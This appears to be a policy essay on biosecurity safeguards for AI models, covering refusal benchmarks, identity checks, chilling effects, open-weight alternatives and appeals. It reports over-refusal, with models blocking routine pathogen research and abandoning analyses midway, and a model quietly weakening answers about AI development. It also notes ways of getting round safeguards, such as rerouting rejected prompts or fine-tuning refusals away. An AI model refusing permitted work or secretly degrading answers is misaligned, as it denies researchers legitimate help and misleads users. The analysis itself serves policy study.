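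Tests by LatchBio, a company that makes data-analysis software for biologists, show that refusals can affect some fields of biology much more than others. LatchBio tested Fable 5.1 on its own benchmarks in 10,552 runs on the day the model was released. The model almost always refused tasks on pathogen biology, including antimicrobial resistance. On one benchmark for developing treatments, it answered only 7 of 100 tasks. It never refused tasks on model organisms such as zebrafish and mice. Outside the biosecurity tests, most refusals came after the model had begun its analysis, so a researcher without a fallback model could lose work in progress.

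On the benchmark that Wintermute and colleagues built with LatchBio, models tended to refuse routine tasks more often than hazardous ones. This tendency grew stronger from biosafety level 1 to level 3, which covers work on organisms such as the tuberculosis bacterium. The benchmark had too few level 4 tasks to draw a conclusion. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* quotes Patrick Boyle of American Wetware, which helped build the benchmark, describing his daily experience with frontier models as "one of frustration".

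OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers". In *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, a virologist in Taiwan described paying for a personal account because the university had no budget for an institutional one. OpenAI's filter blocked a question about whether the acidity inside cells changes during a viral infection. Another user feared that the restrictions would add to the shortages of software, computing and reagents that scientists in Brazil already face.

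The thread shows how escalation and institutional verification can work badly together, when a flag sends a researcher to a programme that doesn't accept individuals. It can't show how common these problems are, because people who have no trouble are unlikely to post in such a thread.

A doctoral student in the United States suggested verifying individuals each year through a background check, evidence of work in biology, a publication search and a questionnaire. This would help scientists whose departments pay for personal accounts. But the student noted that background checks are easy for US citizens, so even this remedy would favour people who live where records are easy to check.

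Rules based on nationality can exclude researchers more abruptly. *Anthropic cuts top-tier AI access after US foreigner ban* (Martin, 2026) reports that the June order barred foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Fortune (2026) reported that access returned about two weeks later. A biology programme that used nationality as evidence of risk could shut out the same people for much longer.

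A user's location has some bearing on risk. Common Dreams, quoting NBC News, reports that in each of the five cases Anthropic described in September, the company suspected links to a government or military in a country it had banned, deliberate concealment, or both. Anthropic's terms exclude only a few regions, including China, Iran and Russia, but a rule based on country treats scientists who live under a hostile government as if they worked for it. Some of the diseases that biology filters restrict most are also endemic in countries where laboratories have the least money for enterprise accounts.

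### Whether people ask less

People may avoid asking legitimate questions because they think someone is watching. EFF asserts that users would be "chilled" without privacy protections, but offers no measurement. The best-known studies examine what happened after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of US government surveillance in June 2013. *Chilling Effects* (Jonathon Penney, 2016) found that views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell. *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker, 2017) found that Google searches fell for terms that people thought could get them into trouble with the US government.

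These studies make it plausible that some people would ask an AI service less about pathogens if they had to give their name or knew that it might report them. But they are little help in estimating how many, because news of secret government surveillance is more alarming than a company's identity check, and few people read about terrorism for work. A virologist with approved access might even ask more, because the approval makes clear what is allowed. A student or a journalist with a passing interest has less reason to go through a check and would probably be easier to put off.

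Both identity checks and escalation could discourage people from asking questions. An identity check makes it obvious to every user that they are being watched, while under escalation the effect depends on what users believe about the software that reads their questions. Some of the questions people stop asking might be dangerous, and supporters of verification would count those as successful deterrence. A fall in the total number of questions wouldn't show whether the lost ones were dangerous or harmless.

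### Moving to another service

Both designs are much less effective if a user can get the same help from a model that has no checks. In one of Anthropic's September cases, a third-party platform automatically sent rejected prompts to another AI model, according to Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*.

Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, are the hardest case. Once a user runs a copy on their own computer, the developer can't monitor it, ask for identification or take it back. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* adds that further training can remove a model's refusals.

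SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* estimates that closed models are only about four months ahead of open-weight models in capability. Even the most cautious open-weight model in its test refused fewer than half of the hazardous prompts. Specialised tools are also often open. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* cites a survey that found 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries and examined 57 leading ones in detail. Of the tools it classed as potentially dangerous, 61.5% were fully open-source.

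It is less clear how much these models would help an attacker. In a randomised study of 153 people, access to language models from mid-2025 did not significantly improve novices' ability to complete laboratory tasks related to making a virus. IFP, whose coauthors helped fund the study, notes that the group with access still did better on 16 of 17 tasks. In a 2026 study of tasks done entirely on a computer, novices with a model were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. If open-weight models trail the leading models by about four months, the best open-weight models today are well ahead of those in the laboratory study, and its reassuring result may no longer apply to them.

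SecureBio concludes that even the best safeguards offer little practical security if capable, permissive models are freely available. I think that goes slightly too far. In August Anthropic judged that Fable 5 could give an attacker capabilities unavailable elsewhere. Checking users of such a model is useful until other models catch up, and the company can then apply the check to its next model. A four-month lead would still give governments and laboratories some time to prepare, although the lead in biology may differ from the lead in general capability. There is less reason to burden honest users once the same help is freely available, so companies should relax old restrictions as well as add new ones.

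DNA providers face a similar problem, because those that screen compete with others that don't. IFP modelled an attacker who can try one provider after another and may be deterred, caught or reported along the way. In the model, raising the share of providers that screen from 10% to 20% made almost no difference to security, but security improved rapidly once the share passed 50% to 60%. IFP therefore aims for more than 80%.

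A simplified calculation shows why it matters whether attackers know which providers screen. Suppose 80% of providers screen and their screening works 90% of the time. An order to a provider chosen at random gets through 28% of the time (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1). If each failure has a 50% chance of stopping the attacker, they eventually succeed about 44% of the time. If they know which providers don't screen, they succeed on the first attempt. IFP therefore opposes publishing lists of providers that screen. It compares the resulting uncertainty to that created by hidden tracking devices in cars, which reduced theft in some American cities even though fewer than 2% of cars had one.

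AI companies can't rely much on that kind of uncertainty. Trying another chatbot takes seconds and costs little, a refusal rarely leads to a police report, and anyone can look up which models have open weights. Getting 80% of AI companies to verify users would achieve less than getting 80% of DNA providers to do so, because one capable open-weight model can serve everyone who wants to avoid the checks, while a DNA provider has to make and ship each order.

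Customers can push companies towards better checks, too. IFP spoke to a German DNA provider that adopted a premium screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for US federal grants. Research funders could similarly favour AI services with good safeguards, as long as honest researchers can get access. The virologist in Taiwan wrote that the restrictions were forcing a switch to other services. When users leave, the company can no longer see what they do, so a needlessly broad filter is a security problem as well as an inconvenience.

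### What a stopped user is told

A user who is asked for verification learns something about what the company is watching. Banks avoid the equivalent problem by not telling customers about suspicious activity reports. But an honest researcher who is refused without explanation can't correct any mistake behind the refusal.

Users objected strongly when they learned from a 319-page document that Fable 5 would quietly weaken some answers about AI development. Fortune (2026) reported that the backlash began within hours of the model's release and that Anthropic had changed the policy by 11 June.

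A company can explain a restriction without disclosing exactly how its classifier works. It could name the broad subject, say whether the user can get verified, and give a way to contest the decision. The user in the forum thread asked OpenAI's Codex to show whatever part of an answer was allowed, but received only the same warning again. Anthropic lets people retry a failed identity check, contact staff through a form and appeal against a ban. EFF complains that the GUARD Act gives people no way to appeal if a system estimates their age wrongly.

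The person who reviews an appeal needs the authority to reverse the decision and enough knowledge of biology to understand the work. The reviewer should also see the account's history, since people who misuse the service can appeal too. Evidence submitted for an appeal needs an early deletion date, given what happened to Discord's users. When an appeal succeeds, the company can use the reviewed false positive to improve the filter.
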